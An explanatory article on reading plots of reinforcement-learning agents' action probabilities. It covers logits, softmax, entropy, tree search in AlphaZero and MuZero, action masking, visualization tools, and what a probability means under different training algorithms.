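# Reading a trained policy's action preferences: what plots of action probabilities reveal about a reinforcement-learning agent

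## Policies, action probabilities and search

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. At each decision, many agents use a neural network to give every available action a probability. The agent then either draws an action at random according to those probabilities or takes the most likely one. Researchers record and plot the probabilities, hoping to find out what the agent has learned. The horizontal axis of a plot may cover the course of a game, the search for a single move, or months of training, and readers need to know which it is to interpret the plot.

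An agent stands at a junction in a small maze. The *state* is the situation it must act in, which here consists of the layout of the walls, the agent's square and the position of the exit. Three corridors leave the junction, so the agent has three *actions*: north, east and south. Reaching the exit yields a *reward* of 1, discounted so that a late exit is worth less than an early one. A *policy* is the learned rule that gives a probability to each action available in a state. In the usual notation, which Bista (2026) also uses in *Reinforcement Learning*, s is a state, a is an action, r is a reward and π is a policy, so π(a|s) is the probability of action a in state s. The probabilities of all the actions in a state form the *action distribution*, and the most probable action is the *greedy action*.

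Board games fit the same scheme, with the position as the state and the result as the reward, but the distributions cover far more actions. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaZero, a DeepMind program whose chess network assigns probabilities to 4,672 moves, most of which are illegal in any given position. The program sets the probabilities of illegal moves to zero and rescales the rest to sum to one, so the zeros on a plot of its move probabilities come from the rules of chess and aren't evidence of learning.

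### From logits to probabilities

A network does not produce probabilities directly. Its last layer gives each action a raw score, the *logit*, which can be any number, positive or negative. The *softmax* function turns the logits z into probabilities p:

p(a) = exp(z(a)) / [sum of exp(z(b)) over all actions b]

Suppose the logits at the junction are 2 for north, 1 for east and 0 for south. Their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which sum to 11.11, and dividing each by the sum gives probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Adding 5 to every logit multiplies each exponential by about 148, but this factor cancels in the division, so the probabilities don't change. McGill University's *Gradient-Bandit Algorithms* (2023), a set of course slides, makes the same point by adding 1000. The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, and an action whose logit is 1 higher than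 another's is always e, or about 2.72, times as likely. A plot in which north's logit rises from 2 to 7 may therefore show no change in the policy, if the other logits also rise by 5.

Multiplying the logits, however, changes the probabilities. Doubling them to 4, 2 and 0 gives probabilities of 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. The actions keep the same order, but the distribution is much sharper. Programs often scale logits this way by dividing them by a number called the *temperature* before the softmax (a temperature of 0.5 doubles them), so two plots of the same network at different temperatures can give different impressions of how strongly it favors one action.

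*Entropy* measures that spread. It is the sum of −p(a) log₂ p(a) over the actions, in bits. At the junction the three terms are 0.39, 0.50 and 0.31, which add up to about 1.2 bits. Three equally likely actions would give 1.58 bits, the maximum for three, and a policy that always went north would give zero. Doubling the logits lowers the entropy to 0.64 bits. Entropy doesn't show which action is most likely, so swapping the probabilities of north and south in the original policy would leave it at 1.2 bits.

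Logits are also called *action preferences*, a usage that follows Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's standard textbook. Lecture slides from the University of Edinburgh describe the preferences as parameters. A preference is a number in a network and does not imply desire. According to the textbook passage reproduced in the online reading notes *2.7 Gradient Bandits*, the agent takes an action more often when its preference is larger, but the preference "has no interpretation in terms of reward". The *action value*, Q(s, a), is the estimated future reward after taking action a in state s. A logit of 2 for north does not mean that north has an action value of 2, and how closely the ranking of the logits follows the ranking of the values depends on the training algorithm.

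### Monte Carlo tree search

An agent can act on its policy straight away, or it can first look ahead. *Monte Carlo tree search* (MCTS) is a way of looking ahead that simulates many continuations and counts how often it tries each action. AlphaZero runs it with a network that has two outputs for every position: a probability for each move, and a single value estimating how the game will end. The network's action distribution, as the search receives it, is the *prior*. (It has nothing to do with the priors of Bayesian statistics.)

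The search builds a tree whose root is the current state and whose branches are actions. For each branch, the program stores the prior P, a visit count N that starts at zero, and a running mean Q of the values found beneath it.

*Selection* comes first. Starting at the root, the program repeatedly follows the branch with the highest score until it reaches the edge of the tree. The score comes from the PUCT rule, short for "predictor plus upper confidence bounds applied to trees". *OptionZero* (2025), a paper on planning with learned multi-step actions, gives it in its common form:

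score(s, a) = Q(s, a) + c × P(s, a) × √N(s) / (1 + N(s, a))

Here Q(s, a) is the mean value found so far for action a in state s, P(s, a) is the action's prior probability, and N(s, a) is the number of times the search has tried it. N(s) is the sum of those counts over all actions in s, and the constant c sets the weight of the prior. The term after the plus sign is an exploration bonus, which is large for an action with a high prior and few visits and shrinks as visits accumulate.

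Suppose the search at the junction has made 16 visits: 10 to north, 5 to east and 1 to south, with mean values of 0.40, 0.60 and 0.10. With c at 1.25 and the priors from the softmax example, north scores 0.40 + 0.30 = 0.70, east 0.60 + 0.20 = 0.80 and south 0.10 + 0.23 = 0.33. The next simulation goes east, although the network's prior for north is nearly three times its prior for east.

In *expansion*, the program adds the new state at the edge of the tree as a node and gives its branches their priors from the network. *Evaluation* happens at the same time, because the same pass through the network also produces the value estimate. Older versions of MCTS estimated the value by playing random moves to the end of the game. In the *back-up*, the program retraces its path up the tree, adding one to each visit count and updating each mean with the new estimate. If the simulation through east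 returns 0.90, east's count rises from 5 to 6 and its mean rises from 0.60 to (5 × 0.60 + 0.90) / 6 = 0.65.

When the simulations run out, the program chooses an action based on the *visit distribution*, which is the share of simulations that went to each action at the root. After 17 visits, the shares are 0.59 for north, 0.35 for east and 0.06 for south, still close to the prior. AlphaZero used 800 simulations per move in training. After that many, east would have nearly nine-tenths of the visits if the three actions' mean values stayed at 0.40, 0.65 and 0.10, even though its prior was 0.24. A plot labelled "move probabilities" may show either the prior or the visit distribution, and the two can disagree about the best move.

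Implementation details also affect these quantities. During training, Silver and colleagues added random noise to the prior at the root so that the program would try moves it would otherwise neglect, so a root prior logged from a training game differs from the network's output. In those games AlphaZero picked moves in proportion to their visits, whereas in evaluation matches it always took the most visited. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019), the paper on AlphaZero's successor MuZero, describes an intermediate method for Atari video games. The program raised each visit count to the power 1/T and chose actions in proportion to the results, lowering the temperature T from 1 to 0.5 and then to 0.25 as training went on. At T = 0.5, the counts 10, 6 and 1 give probabilities of 0.73, 0.26 and 0.01. A plot of how often MuZero took its most-visited action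 would therefore rise at each change of T even if the network and its searches had not changed.

MuZero also replaces the constant c with a factor that grows slowly with the number of visits. The factor starts at 1.25, is only 0.04 higher after 800 simulations, and has more than doubled after 80,000, so the prior fades more slowly in a long search than it would with a constant c. Because Atari rewards have no fixed upper limit, MuZero rescales its Q values using the lowest and highest values found in the tree so far. A rescaled value of 1 is therefore the highest found in that search, which may still be poor.

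Visit shares are also coarse. MuZero ran 50 simulations per move on Atari, so its visit shares are multiples of 0.02. The same paper reports that MuZero could learn Ms. Pacman even with fewer simulations per move than the game's eight actions. Such a search must leave some actions unvisited, so an action with a share of zero may be a good one that the search never tried.

### Four axes

The same kind of curve can run along four different axes, and a rising line means something different on each.

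In a plot along a *path*, the points are successive moves in one game or one walk through the maze. The network stays fixed, but the state changes at every step, and the set of available actions may change too. If the probability of north rises from 0.67 to 0.95 over three steps, the agent has reached squares where the policy favours north more strongly, without learning anything between steps.

In a plot of *one tree search*, the points are successive simulations. The state and network stay fixed, while the visit counts and mean values change. The root prior is therefore a flat line, and the curves worth watching are the visit shares and the values, as when east overtakes north in the example above.

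When a plot follows a policy across *training*, its points are *checkpoints*, copies of the network saved at intervals. The weights change between checkpoints, so the comparison isolates their effect only if the researcher holds the state fixed. In an early example of a plot across training, Silver and colleagues charted the share of AlphaZero's self-play games that contained each of the twelve most popular human chess openings. The curves show how often moves were played after search and added noise, so a change in one could come from the prior, the value estimates that steer the search, or both.

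The last axis is the network's *layers* during a single computation. The state and weights stay fixed. Using a technique called the logit lens, researchers pass the activations after each layer through the network's output head to see which action would have the highest probability if the computation stopped there. Researchers compute these intermediate distributions only for analysis; the agent never uses them to choose an action, as it can with the prior or the visit distribution.

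### Three claims a plot may seem to support

Someone who sees a probability of 0.67 for north may conclude that the agent tends to go north at this junction, that its network has worked out a route to the exit, or that it prefers north because that route is the shortest. These claims need different evidence, because the first is about what the policy tends to do, the second is about what its network has computed, and the third is about why it prefers one action to another.

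A plot of action probabilities is nearly enough to show how an agent tends to act in a given state, provided the reader knows how the agent turns the distribution into a move. If the plot gives north a probability of about two thirds at a junction, an agent that samples from the distribution will go north there about two times in three. A greedy agent, which takes the most probable action, will go north every time, and one that searches first may go east. Describing how an agent behaves at junctions in general requires data from many junctions.

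A network can choose good moves even when its value estimates are wrong, which makes it harder to establish what it has computed. In *Policy-Value Alignment and Robustness in Search-based Multi-Agent Learning*, Grupen, Hanlon and colleagues (2023) trained AlphaZero on noughts and crosses, a game small enough to check the network's value estimate in every legal position. The program quickly learned to play optimally, but its value estimates were wrong in many positions, and the errors were worst in positions that training had seldom or never reached. Sometimes the network confidently predicted a loss where the player to move could win. In some of these cases, the policy output gave high probability to the winning move, so someone looking only at the move probabilities would have wrongly concluded that the network recognised the position as won.

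Grupen and colleagues also propose measuring the conflict with the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the search policy and a softmax over the values of the positions one move ahead. This divergence measures how far apart two distributions are. I would not read much into its absolute size.

Values run only from −1 to 1, so the softmax can make a winning move at most e², or about 7.4, times as likely as a losing one. With one winning move and four losing ones, perfect values would give the winning move a probability of only 0.65, and a policy that correctly gave it a probability of 1 would still be scored as misaligned. The individual contradictions between the policy and value outputs do not depend on this measure.

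The reason for a preference is even harder to determine. Suppose the exit lay to the north in every maze the agent trained on. A network that had only learned to head north and a network that traced the corridors to the exit could both give north a probability of 0.67 at this junction, so that number alone would not distinguish them. Moving the exit to the south while leaving everything else in place might, because only the first network would still prefer north. Grupen and colleagues wrote in 2023 that researchers had a very limited understanding of why the networks inside programs like AlphaZero decide as they do, even though anyone with the network can print out its move probabilities.

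## How action preferences are recorded and plotted

Computing a network's action probabilities takes one pass through the network per state. Comparing two sets of probabilities is harder because they also depend on which states the researcher fed in, how the program treats illegal actions, and whether a search has already changed the probabilities. The following procedure settles these matters before plotting.

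1. Choose the *probe states*, a set of states that stays the same for every checkpoint, layer or model in the comparison. For the maze agent, they might be all the junctions in twenty mazes.
2. Mask illegal actions exactly as the agent does when it acts.
3. Record the logits as well as the probabilities, and note the temperature.
4. If the agent searches, record the prior, the action values and the visit counts separately, along with the number of simulations and any noise the program added at the root.
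5. Repeat the recording on training runs with different seeds. (A *seed* is the number that fixes the random choices of a run.)
6. Plot the results, and state on the plot which quantity it contains and what the horizontal axis covers.

Masking can change the plotted probabilities considerably. Suppose the network at the junction has a fourth output for west, where there is a wall, and gives it a logit of 1.5. Without a mask, the softmax gives west a probability of 0.29, and north drops from 0.67 to 0.47. The usual remedy, described in *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Huang and Ontañón, 2020), is to replace the illegal action's logit with a huge negative number before the softmax. In the paper's example, four actions with equal logits each have a probability of 0.25, and masking one raises the other three to 0.33.

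They also show that a masked logit receives a gradient of zero, so training in that state does not adjust it. The logit for west at the junction therefore comes from what the network learned in other states, and it can be large. Huang and Ontañón trained agents with a mask to harvest resources in a small strategy game and then removed the mask. On the largest map, the average return fell from 40 to about 17, and in episodes of at most 200 steps the agents chose an invalid unit about 150 times. If an agent always acts with a mask, an unmasked plot would therefore include preferences that never affect its behaviour. In some mazes, though, an agent may walk into a wall and stay where it is. West is then a legal action, so the plot should include its probability.

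Logits are worth storing because probabilities of 0.0001 and 0.00001 both look like zero on a plot, but their logits differ by 2.3. A researcher can also use logits to recompute the distribution at another temperature. Adding a constant to every logit doesn't change the probabilities, so subtracting each state's mean logit makes checkpoints easier to compare.

A log needs to record both the prior and the visits. In Leela Chess Zero, a chess engine trained by AlphaZero's method, training fits the prior to the visit shares at the root (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025, *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*). A log with only one of the two cannot show how far apart they were at a given checkpoint.

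Two training runs that differ only in their random seed can produce quite different policies. Groß, Klauck and colleagues, in *Glyph-Based Visual Analysis of Q-Learning Based Action Policy Ensembles on Racetrack*, trained cars in a grid game where each action accelerates the car by one unit in one of eight directions or leaves its velocity unchanged. On a map with several goal lines, the car from one run drove to the upper-left goal even from places where another goal was closer. The car from a run with a different seed generally headed for the nearest goal but stood still at some positions. Averaging the action probabilities from such runs would misrepresent both policies. If one run gives north a probability of 1 and another gives east a probability of 1, the mean is 0.5 for each, which looks like indecision, so it is safer to draw a separate line for each seed.

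### Bars, heat maps and stacked areas

A *bar chart* with one bar per action shows the probability of every action in a single state. It omits the overall level of the logits, which rarely matters, and covers only that state.

A *heat map* covers many states at once, with a row for each state, a column for each action and a colour for each probability. A column that is dark in every row reveals a policy that favours one action everywhere, which a reader could easily miss across many bar charts. However, small probabilities are hard to distinguish. On an ordinary colour scale, 0.001 and 0.01 look the same, though one is ten times the other. The map also doesn't show how often the agent visits each state, if at all, because every row has the same height. A map for AlphaZero's chess network would need 4,672 columns, nearly all of them blank in any row, so a researcher would have to show a few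 moves separately and group the rest.

*Stacked areas* show the action probabilities in one probe state across checkpoints. Each action has a band whose thickness is its probability, and the bands add up to one. The plot shows the full distribution at every checkpoint, but only the bottom band has a level base. If north at the bottom shrinks from 0.67 to 0.40 while south at the top grows from 0.09 to 0.36, the band for east slides down the page although its probability is still 0.24. The edges between checkpoints are interpolated, so the plot would not show a preference that reversed and then reversed back between two checkpoints.

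### Arrows on a maze

Mazes allow a more compact display, with one arrow in each square. The post *[ASoT] Policy Trajectory Visualization*, from the winter 2022 cohort of the research programme SERI MATS, draws such arrows for a maze-solving network as it trains. Each arrow is the sum of the direction vectors, weighted by the probabilities of the actions:

arrow = (p(east) − p(west), p(north) − p(south))

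At the junction this gives (0.24, 0.58), an arrow of length 0.63 that points about 23 degrees east of north. The arrow shows the agent's average displacement if it chose many times from that square. The agent can go north or east, but it cannot move in the arrow's direction.

Averaging loses information, most plainly when the actions cancel out. If the policy gives left and right a probability of 0.5 each in a square, the arrow is (0.5 − 0.5, 0 − 0) and has no length. A uniform distribution over four directions also produces an arrow with no length, (0.25 − 0.25, 0.25 − 0.25). But the first policy never moves the agent out of its row from that square, while the second does so half the time, and their entropies are 1 bit and 2 bits respectively. This loss is unavoidable because four probabilities that add up to one contain three independent numbers, and an arrow on a page can show only two.

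The arrow's length is not a good measure of confidence either. A policy split evenly between north and east has an arrow of length 0.71, while one split evenly between west and east has an arrow of length zero, although both have an entropy of 1 bit. Drawing a separate arrow for each action avoids this problem but clutters a large maze. Shading each square by its entropy would distinguish the two zero-length arrows described earlier and take up little space.

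Groß and colleagues faced the same trade-off and offer three symbols, or *glyphs*, with increasing detail. Their cars learned by Q-learning and take the action with the highest action value, so the glyphs show action values instead of probabilities. The simplest glyph is a teardrop that points in the direction of the chosen acceleration. It doesn't show whether another action has nearly the same value. On one map, the teardrops at several positions pointed towards the goal after 70% of the training episodes but showed the car standing still at the end of training, although the action values had changed only a little.

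A more detailed teardrop shows the sum of all the directions, weighted by their action values. Nine equal values cancel out, so a car with nine equally good options would get the same upright black drop as a car that will crash whatever it does. Only the most detailed symbol, the Q-Glyph, shows the nine values separately. It has a ring for leaving the velocity unchanged and eight spikes around it, which point outwards for positive values and inwards for negative ones. Rewards in the game run from −100 to 100, and by default the program cuts values off at the same limits. The networks predicted values below −1,500, however, so even in the Q-Glyph a value of −150 looks the same as one of −1,500. The user can switch to the full range, but the differences between ordinary values then look very small.

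### Entropy, divergence and rank correlation

Some plots reduce each distribution to a single number so that a long series fits on one line. A common choice is *entropy along a path*, which shows how spread out each distribution is but not which actions it favors. Entropy also depends on the number of legal actions. Its maximum is 1 bit in a corridor with two ways to go and 1.58 bits at a junction with three, so the curve for an agent that moved at random would jump at every junction without any learning. Dividing each entropy by the maximum for that state puts all the values on a scale from 0 to 1.

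*Divergence* compares two distributions over the same actions, such as those of two checkpoints in one probe state. The Kullback-Leibler divergence and the total variation distance between distributions p and q are:

KL(p, q) = sum of p(a) × log₂(p(a) / q(a)) over all actions a

TV(p, q) = half the sum of |p(a) − q(a)| over all actions a

The Jensen-Shannon divergence is the average of the KL divergences from p and from q to the midpoint between them. Swapping the probabilities of north and south at the junction leaves the entropy unchanged but gives a KL divergence of 1.66 bits, a Jensen-Shannon divergence of 0.36 bits and a total variation of 0.58, so values from different measures are not interchangeable. None of the three shows which action gained probability. Total variation is the easiest to interpret, since it is the amount of probability that has to move to turn one distribution into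 the other. The KL divergence generally changes if p and q are swapped, and it becomes infinite if q gives zero probability to an action that p might take, which can happen when only one of the policies has a mask.

Smoothing can hide much more. Huang and Ontañón plot the KL divergence between the current and target policies during training, averaged over four seeds and smoothed with a weight of 0.9. That weight reduces a spike lasting one recording to about a tenth of its height.

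*Rank correlation* compares only the order of the actions. Kendall's tau, the version that Sandmann and colleagues use, is the number of action pairs that two distributions rank the same way minus the number they rank differently, divided by the total number of pairs. It is 1 for identical orders and −1 for reversed orders, as in the swap of north and south. Doubling the logits sharpens the distribution but leaves tau at 1.

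Entropy and tau are more informative together, because entropy can stay flat while the ranking of actions changes. For example, Sandmann and colleagues applied the logit lens after each of Leela Chess Zero's 15 layers. The entropy of the resulting distributions stayed roughly constant, but their rank correlation with the final output was near zero through the middle layers and rose sharply only in the last few. They conclude that the network reorders its moves from layer to layer instead of gradually sharpening an early choice.

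Tau has a weakness in chess, however, because it counts every pair of moves equally. A position with 30 legal moves has 435 pairs, most of them between moves that the network would hardly ever play. Swapping the two best moves lowers tau only from 1 to 0.995, and tau can be near zero even when the top move stays the same. Sandmann and colleagues provide better evidence that the top move changes, from a tournament in which they played the top move from each layer's distribution. The distribution after layer 10 reached a playing strength of 1,082 Elo, against 2,268 for the full network.

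### Fixed probe states and visited states

When a researcher compares checkpoints by letting each one play and recording its action probabilities, both the policy and the states it visits change between checkpoints. Metz, Bykovets and colleagues (2023) point out in *VISITOR* that someone testing an image classifier can choose every test image, whereas someone testing an agent controls only the starting states, because the policy helps determine all the later ones.

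A greedy agent might follow a ten-square path that starts at a junction. At an early checkpoint, it goes east from there through a series of other junctions, and the entropy is 1.2 bits at every square on the path, including the first. By a later checkpoint, the probabilities of north and east at the first junction have swapped, so the agent goes north into a long corridor where the entropy is 0.1 bits per square. Nothing else about the policy has changed, but the average entropy along the path falls from 1.2 bits to (1.2 + 9 × 0.1) / 10 = 0.21 bits, which makes the agent look far more decisive.

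In *Interactive Visualization for Debugging RL*, Deshpande, Eysenbach and Schneider (2020) share the common expectation that the entropy of the action distribution falls as a policy learns its task, leaving aside any external schedule that reduces exploration. The maze agent's entropy fell, but its policy did not become more decisive in any state. When run on the states from both paths, each of the two checkpoints averages 1.2 bits on the eastern path and 0.21 on the northern one, so the whole drop comes from the change in which states the agent visits.

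Fixed probe states avoid the confusion, but they may include states that the policy never visits. Groß and colleagues evaluate the network at every free cell of the track for every velocity the user selects. With 606 free cells, 121 velocities and ten policies, that makes about 733,000 evaluations, which took 3.2 seconds. Evaluating every state is infeasible for Go, which has roughly 10¹⁷¹ states.

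Some combinations of position and velocity may never occur in a real drive. If they never occurred in training either, the network's preferences there may be arbitrary, and giving them as much space in a plot as the rest can make a sound policy look erratic. Leaving them out is also risky, because the track is slippery and a failed acceleration can carry the car into an unusual state. Researchers can record how often each policy visits each probe state, then fade the rarely visited states instead of deleting them. They can also weight averages by visit frequency, as long as every checkpoint gets the same weights. With separate weights, the average could change between checkpoints because the policy visited different states, even if its preferences in each state stayed the same.

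### Tools for inspecting agents

*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2025) sorts more than 250 papers by whether they explain a policy, a sequence of steps or a single action, and places visual-analysis tools among the methods that explain policies. These tools vary widely in what they display, and several do not show action preferences.

Deshpande and colleagues built Vizarel for debugging. It loads a checkpoint, runs it for a number of episodes and shows the results in linked panels. One panel plots the actions over an episode as a line, or as a changing histogram if the agent provides a distribution. In another, the user draws a loop around a group of recorded states to get a histogram of the actions taken there. This histogram needs careful reading because it pools different states. If the loop includes two junctions, and the agent always goes north at one and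 always east at the other, the histogram can be evenly split even though the policy strongly prefers one action at each junction. The states come from the agent's own episodes, and Deshpande and colleagues recommend running enough episodes to cover the state space well.

VISITOR, the tool by Metz and colleagues, places every recorded state on a two-dimensional map, with similar states close together, and links the map to a curve of the rewards. Clicking on a state shows a bar chart of its action probabilities, with the chosen action in green, so the user can see how close the other actions' probabilities were. Another view merges similar states and highlights where paths split, to help the user find where two policies differ. This view uses the paths but not the probabilities, so a split does not prove that the policies differ. An agent that samples its actions can take two different paths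 from the same state under one unchanged policy.

*TraceVis* (2020), an earlier tool by much the same group as the Racetrack glyphs, shows the outcomes of a large set of simulated drives from every starting position and velocity. It colours each cell of the track by the probability that a drive from there ends in a crash, and raises boxes along the walls to show where the crashes happen. A high crash probability identifies a dangerous place to start, but the bad decision may come many steps later, and the user has to follow individual drives to find it. The glyph tool therefore added the network's values for the alternative actions at each step.

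*Visual Analysis of Action Policy Behavior* (Gros, Groß and colleagues, 2025), from the same line of work, presents a tool that returns to observing the policy from outside. The paper adds traffic to the game, and the tool marks each position with rings that count the *critical states* there, meaning those in which a crash will follow within zero to three steps unless a car changes velocity. A second view replays a drive, showing each action with its intended and actual results. The tool works for any policy, even one whose action probabilities are inaccessible, but it cannot show whether the policy nearly chose another action.

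De Vries and Voskuil plotted the learned model of the environment that MuZero uses for planning. They used MountainCar, a task in which a cart must build up momentum to climb a hill. Its state consists of a position and a velocity, so they could map the whole state space in two dimensions, coloured by the network's estimate of roughly how many steps remain to the top. They also projected the network's internal states onto three axes that capture about 90% of their variation, and compared the states MuZero imagined for a sequence of actions with its encodings of the states that the same actions really produced. The two paths separated, although the estimated values remained similar. The plots do not show action preferences, but the separation matters when recording them. MuZero computes its prior at the root from a real observation, whereas it computes a prior deeper in the tree from an imagined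 state, which may differ from the network's encoding of the state the agent would actually reach.

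## What a probability means under different training algorithms

At a junction with two exits, a policy gives north a probability of 0.73 and east a probability of 0.27. The logits differ by ln(0.73/0.27), which is about 1. Depending on the training algorithm, that difference may measure how much more reward north brings, come from a single lucky episode, or predict how a search will divide its simulations. Several of these readings hold only at *convergence*, when further training no longer changes the policy, and most checkpoints in a plot across training come from before that point.

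### Entropy-regularised learning

In *entropy-regularised* learning, the agent maximises its expected reward plus a bonus for keeping its action distribution spread out. The bonus is τ times the entropy, measured here with natural logarithms, and τ is a temperature that the researcher chooses. Schulman, Chen and Abbeel (2017), in *Equivalence Between Policy Gradients and Soft Q-Learning*, derive the best policy for a family of objectives that includes this one. With the entropy bonus, it is a softmax over action values:

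π(a|s) = exp(Q(s, a)/τ) / [sum of exp(Q(s, b)/τ) over all actions b]

Dividing the probability of north by that of east and taking logarithms gives:

ln π(north|s) − ln π(east|s) = (Q(s, north) − Q(s, east)) / τ

The left side is 1 in the example, so the gap in action value equals τ. At a temperature of 1, north is worth 1 more than east, which in the maze is the difference between reaching the exit at once and never reaching it. At a temperature of 0.1, north is worth only 0.1 more, which is about how much a ten-step detour reduces the return if each step discounts the reward by 1%.

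A reader needs to know τ to work out the gap from the plot. Schulman and colleagues note that rescaling the rewards has the same effect as changing the temperature, so doubling both leaves the policy unchanged. Many researchers lower the temperature during training. If the gap stays at 0.1 while τ falls from 1 to 0.1, the probability of north rises from 0.52 to 0.73, although neither route has become better or worse. At a τ of 0.01, it exceeds 0.9999. *A short variational proof of equivalence between policy gradients and soft Q* (2017) treats standard Q-learning as the limit of this process, with a temperature of zero and no entropy bonus.

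The action values in the formula also differ from ordinary ones because they include the entropy bonuses the agent will collect later. *Reinforcement Learning with Deep Energy-Based Policies* (Haarnoja, Tang and colleagues, 2017) calls them soft Q-values. Suppose that north and east both lead to the exit for the same total reward, that the agent cannot turn back, and that there is no discounting. East is a plain corridor, while north leads to a second junction with two equally good branches. The entropy at that junction is ln 2, or 0.69, so the soft value of north is 0.69τ higher. North is therefore exactly twice as likely as east, 0.67 against 0.33, at any temperature. The agent in effect chooses evenly among three routes, two of which start north, so the 0.67 does not indicate a higher reward.

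Haarnoja and colleagues contrast this with *Boltzmann exploration*, which accounts for only the entropy of the current step. In the example, Boltzmann exploration would give north and east a probability of 0.5 each.

The equation between log-probabilities and true action values holds only at convergence. In soft Q-learning, the program defines its policy as a softmax over its current value estimates, so before convergence the log-probabilities show the gap between estimates that may be inaccurate. Schulman and colleagues remark that the values Q-learning produces are often very inaccurate even when the agent plays well. If a policy is trained directly on the entropy-regularised objective, its log-probabilities don't even show an estimated gap until it converges. To check whether the equation holds, researchers can force the agent to take each action many times from the same probe state, average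 each action's returns, including later entropy bonuses, and compare the difference between the averages with τ times the difference in log-probability.

### A penalty for leaving a reference policy

Instead of an entropy bonus, the objective may include a penalty of τ times the Kullback-Leibler divergence from a fixed *reference policy*. This is the general case that Schulman and colleagues solve:

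π(a|s) = π_ref(a|s) × exp((Q(s, a) − V(s)) / τ)

Training multiplies each action's reference probability by a factor that depends on the action's value. V(s) is a single number for each state that makes the resulting probabilities sum to one. If the reference policy is uniform, this reduces to the entropy-regularised case.

Suppose the reference policy gives north 0.9 and east 0.1, and the trained policy gives them 0.8 and 0.2. North was nine times as likely as east and is now only four times as likely, so the reward favours east, by ln(9/4) × τ, or 0.81τ. A reader who saw only the trained policy would wrongly conclude that the reward favours north. East would become more likely than north only if its reward were more than 2.2τ higher.

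The 0.73 and 0.27 from the start of the section are ambiguous here too. If the reference policy gave both actions equal probability, north is worth τ more than east. If it also gave them 0.73 and 0.27, they are worth the same, and if it gave them 0.9 and 0.1, east is worth 1.2τ more. A plot of such a policy should therefore include the reference probabilities or show the log ratio of the two policies' probabilities. The same applies to language models, whose reinforcement learning often includes a penalty of this kind.

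Actions that are rare under the reference policy are at a disadvantage here. An action with a reference probability of 0.0001 needs a value about 9.2τ higher than one with a reference probability near 1 to become equally probable, and an action with a reference probability of zero stays at zero whatever its reward. A low probability after training may therefore come from the reference policy. The action values also include the penalties the agent will incur later, so an action that leads to a large reward can lose probability if collecting the reward requires behaviour that is very unlikely under the reference policy.

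Here too, the exact conversion from probabilities to values holds only after training converges. Before then, the ratio to the reference shows which actions have gained probability, but its size also depends on how long training has run and which actions the agent happened to sample.

### Plain policy gradients

A *policy-gradient* algorithm without any bonus or penalty adjusts the logits directly. After trying an action A, it computes the *advantage*, which is the reward minus a baseline such as the average reward so far. It then makes A more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

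The softmax determines how much each logit moves. The log-probability of the chosen action is:

ln π(A) = z(A) − ln [sum of exp(z(b)) over all actions b]

Raising z(A) by a small amount increases the first term by that amount, and raising any other logit leaves it alone. Raising any logit z(a), including A's own, increases the second term by π(a) times the amount. The slope of ln π(A) is therefore 1 − π(A) for the chosen action's logit and −π(a) for every other. Multiplying by the advantage and a step size gives the update that *0208 Gradient Bandit*, a programming notebook, implements from Sutton and Barto's textbook:

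z(A) increases by step size × advantage × (1 − π(A))

z(a) decreases by step size × advantage × π(a), for every other action a

Suppose an agent at a junction has probabilities of 0.5 for north, 0.3 for east and 0.2 for south. It goes north, and the advantage is 1. With a step size of 1, the logits change by +0.5, −0.3 and −0.2. The table also shows the changes for an advantage of −1.

| | North | East | South |
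|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| After an advantage of 1 for north | 0.68 | 0.18 | 0.14 |
| After an advantage of −1 for north | 0.32 | 0.43 | 0.26 |

The agent tried neither east nor south, yet the update changed their ratio. East was 1.5 times as likely as south before the update, and is 1.36 times as likely after north succeeds and 1.66 times as likely after north fails. In the last row, east becomes the greedy action even though the update contained no information about it. A plot across training would show east overtaking north at that checkpoint, and a reader could wrongly conclude that the agent had discovered something good to the east.

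These figures are exact for a program that stores a separate logit for every action in every state. A neural network uses the same weights for all states, so an update at one junction also changes the logits at others.

An action's probability can reach 0.73 in one update or over hundreds. If north and east start at 0.5 each and the agent goes north with an advantage of 1, a step size of 1 moves the logits by +0.5 and −0.5 and raises north's probability to 0.73. With a step size of 0.1 and the average reward as the baseline, north reaches 0.73 after about 22 average updates if it is worth 1 more than east, and after about 220 if it is worth 0.1 more. A reader cannot tell from the probability alone whether it reflects a large difference in value early in training or a small one later.

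Training to convergence doesn't reveal the size of the gap either, only which action is best. As long as north is better, the average update keeps pushing the logits apart, so north's probability approaches 1 whether its advantage is large or tiny.

The agent also learns about some actions faster than others, because it learns about an action only by trying it. With the average reward as the baseline, an action's logit changes on average by step size × π(a) × advantage. The logit of an action with probability 0.01 therefore changes fifty times more slowly than that of an action with probability 0.5 and the same advantage. A low probability in a plot may belong to a good action that failed early and that the agent has rarely tried since.

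### Q-learning

A Q-learning agent's network outputs action values rather than probabilities. The agent takes the action with the highest value, except when it moves at random to explore. To draw the same kind of plot as for other agents, a researcher can convert the values to probabilities with a softmax, but must choose the temperature.

Suppose the network's value estimates are 0.6 for north and 0.5 for east. A softmax over these values gives north a probability of 0.52 at a temperature of 1 and 0.73 at a temperature of 0.1. Neither plotted probability describes the agent's behaviour, because it goes north every time, or 95% of the time if it chooses at random between the two exits on one move in ten.

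The problem is worse in long tasks, where one poor move reduces the return only slightly. If going north reaches the exit in 10 steps and going east takes 12, and each step discounts the reward by 1%, their values are 0.904 and 0.886. At a temperature of 1, the softmax gives probabilities of 0.504 and 0.496, so the agent looks undecided even though it never goes east. The Racetrack glyphs described earlier avoid this problem by showing the action values instead.

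Schulman and colleagues prove that soft Q-learning is equivalent to an entropy-regularised policy gradient. The soft Q-learning update is the sum of a policy-gradient step and a correction to the estimated value of the state. Their proof assumes that the agent draws its actions from the softmax at the training temperature, so it does not justify plotting an ordinary Q-learning agent as if it chose actions that way.

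At every checkpoint, the greedy action is the one the agent estimates to have the highest value. It may not be the best action, because those estimates can be inaccurate, and convergence guarantees their accuracy only under conditions that large networks rarely meet.

### AlphaZero's prior and its visits

AlphaZero's training fits the prior to the search's visit distributions, so a prior of 0.73 for a move is a prediction that about 73% of the search's simulations will start with that move. It is not a probability of winning, since a move can have a high prior in a lost position if it is the best one available.

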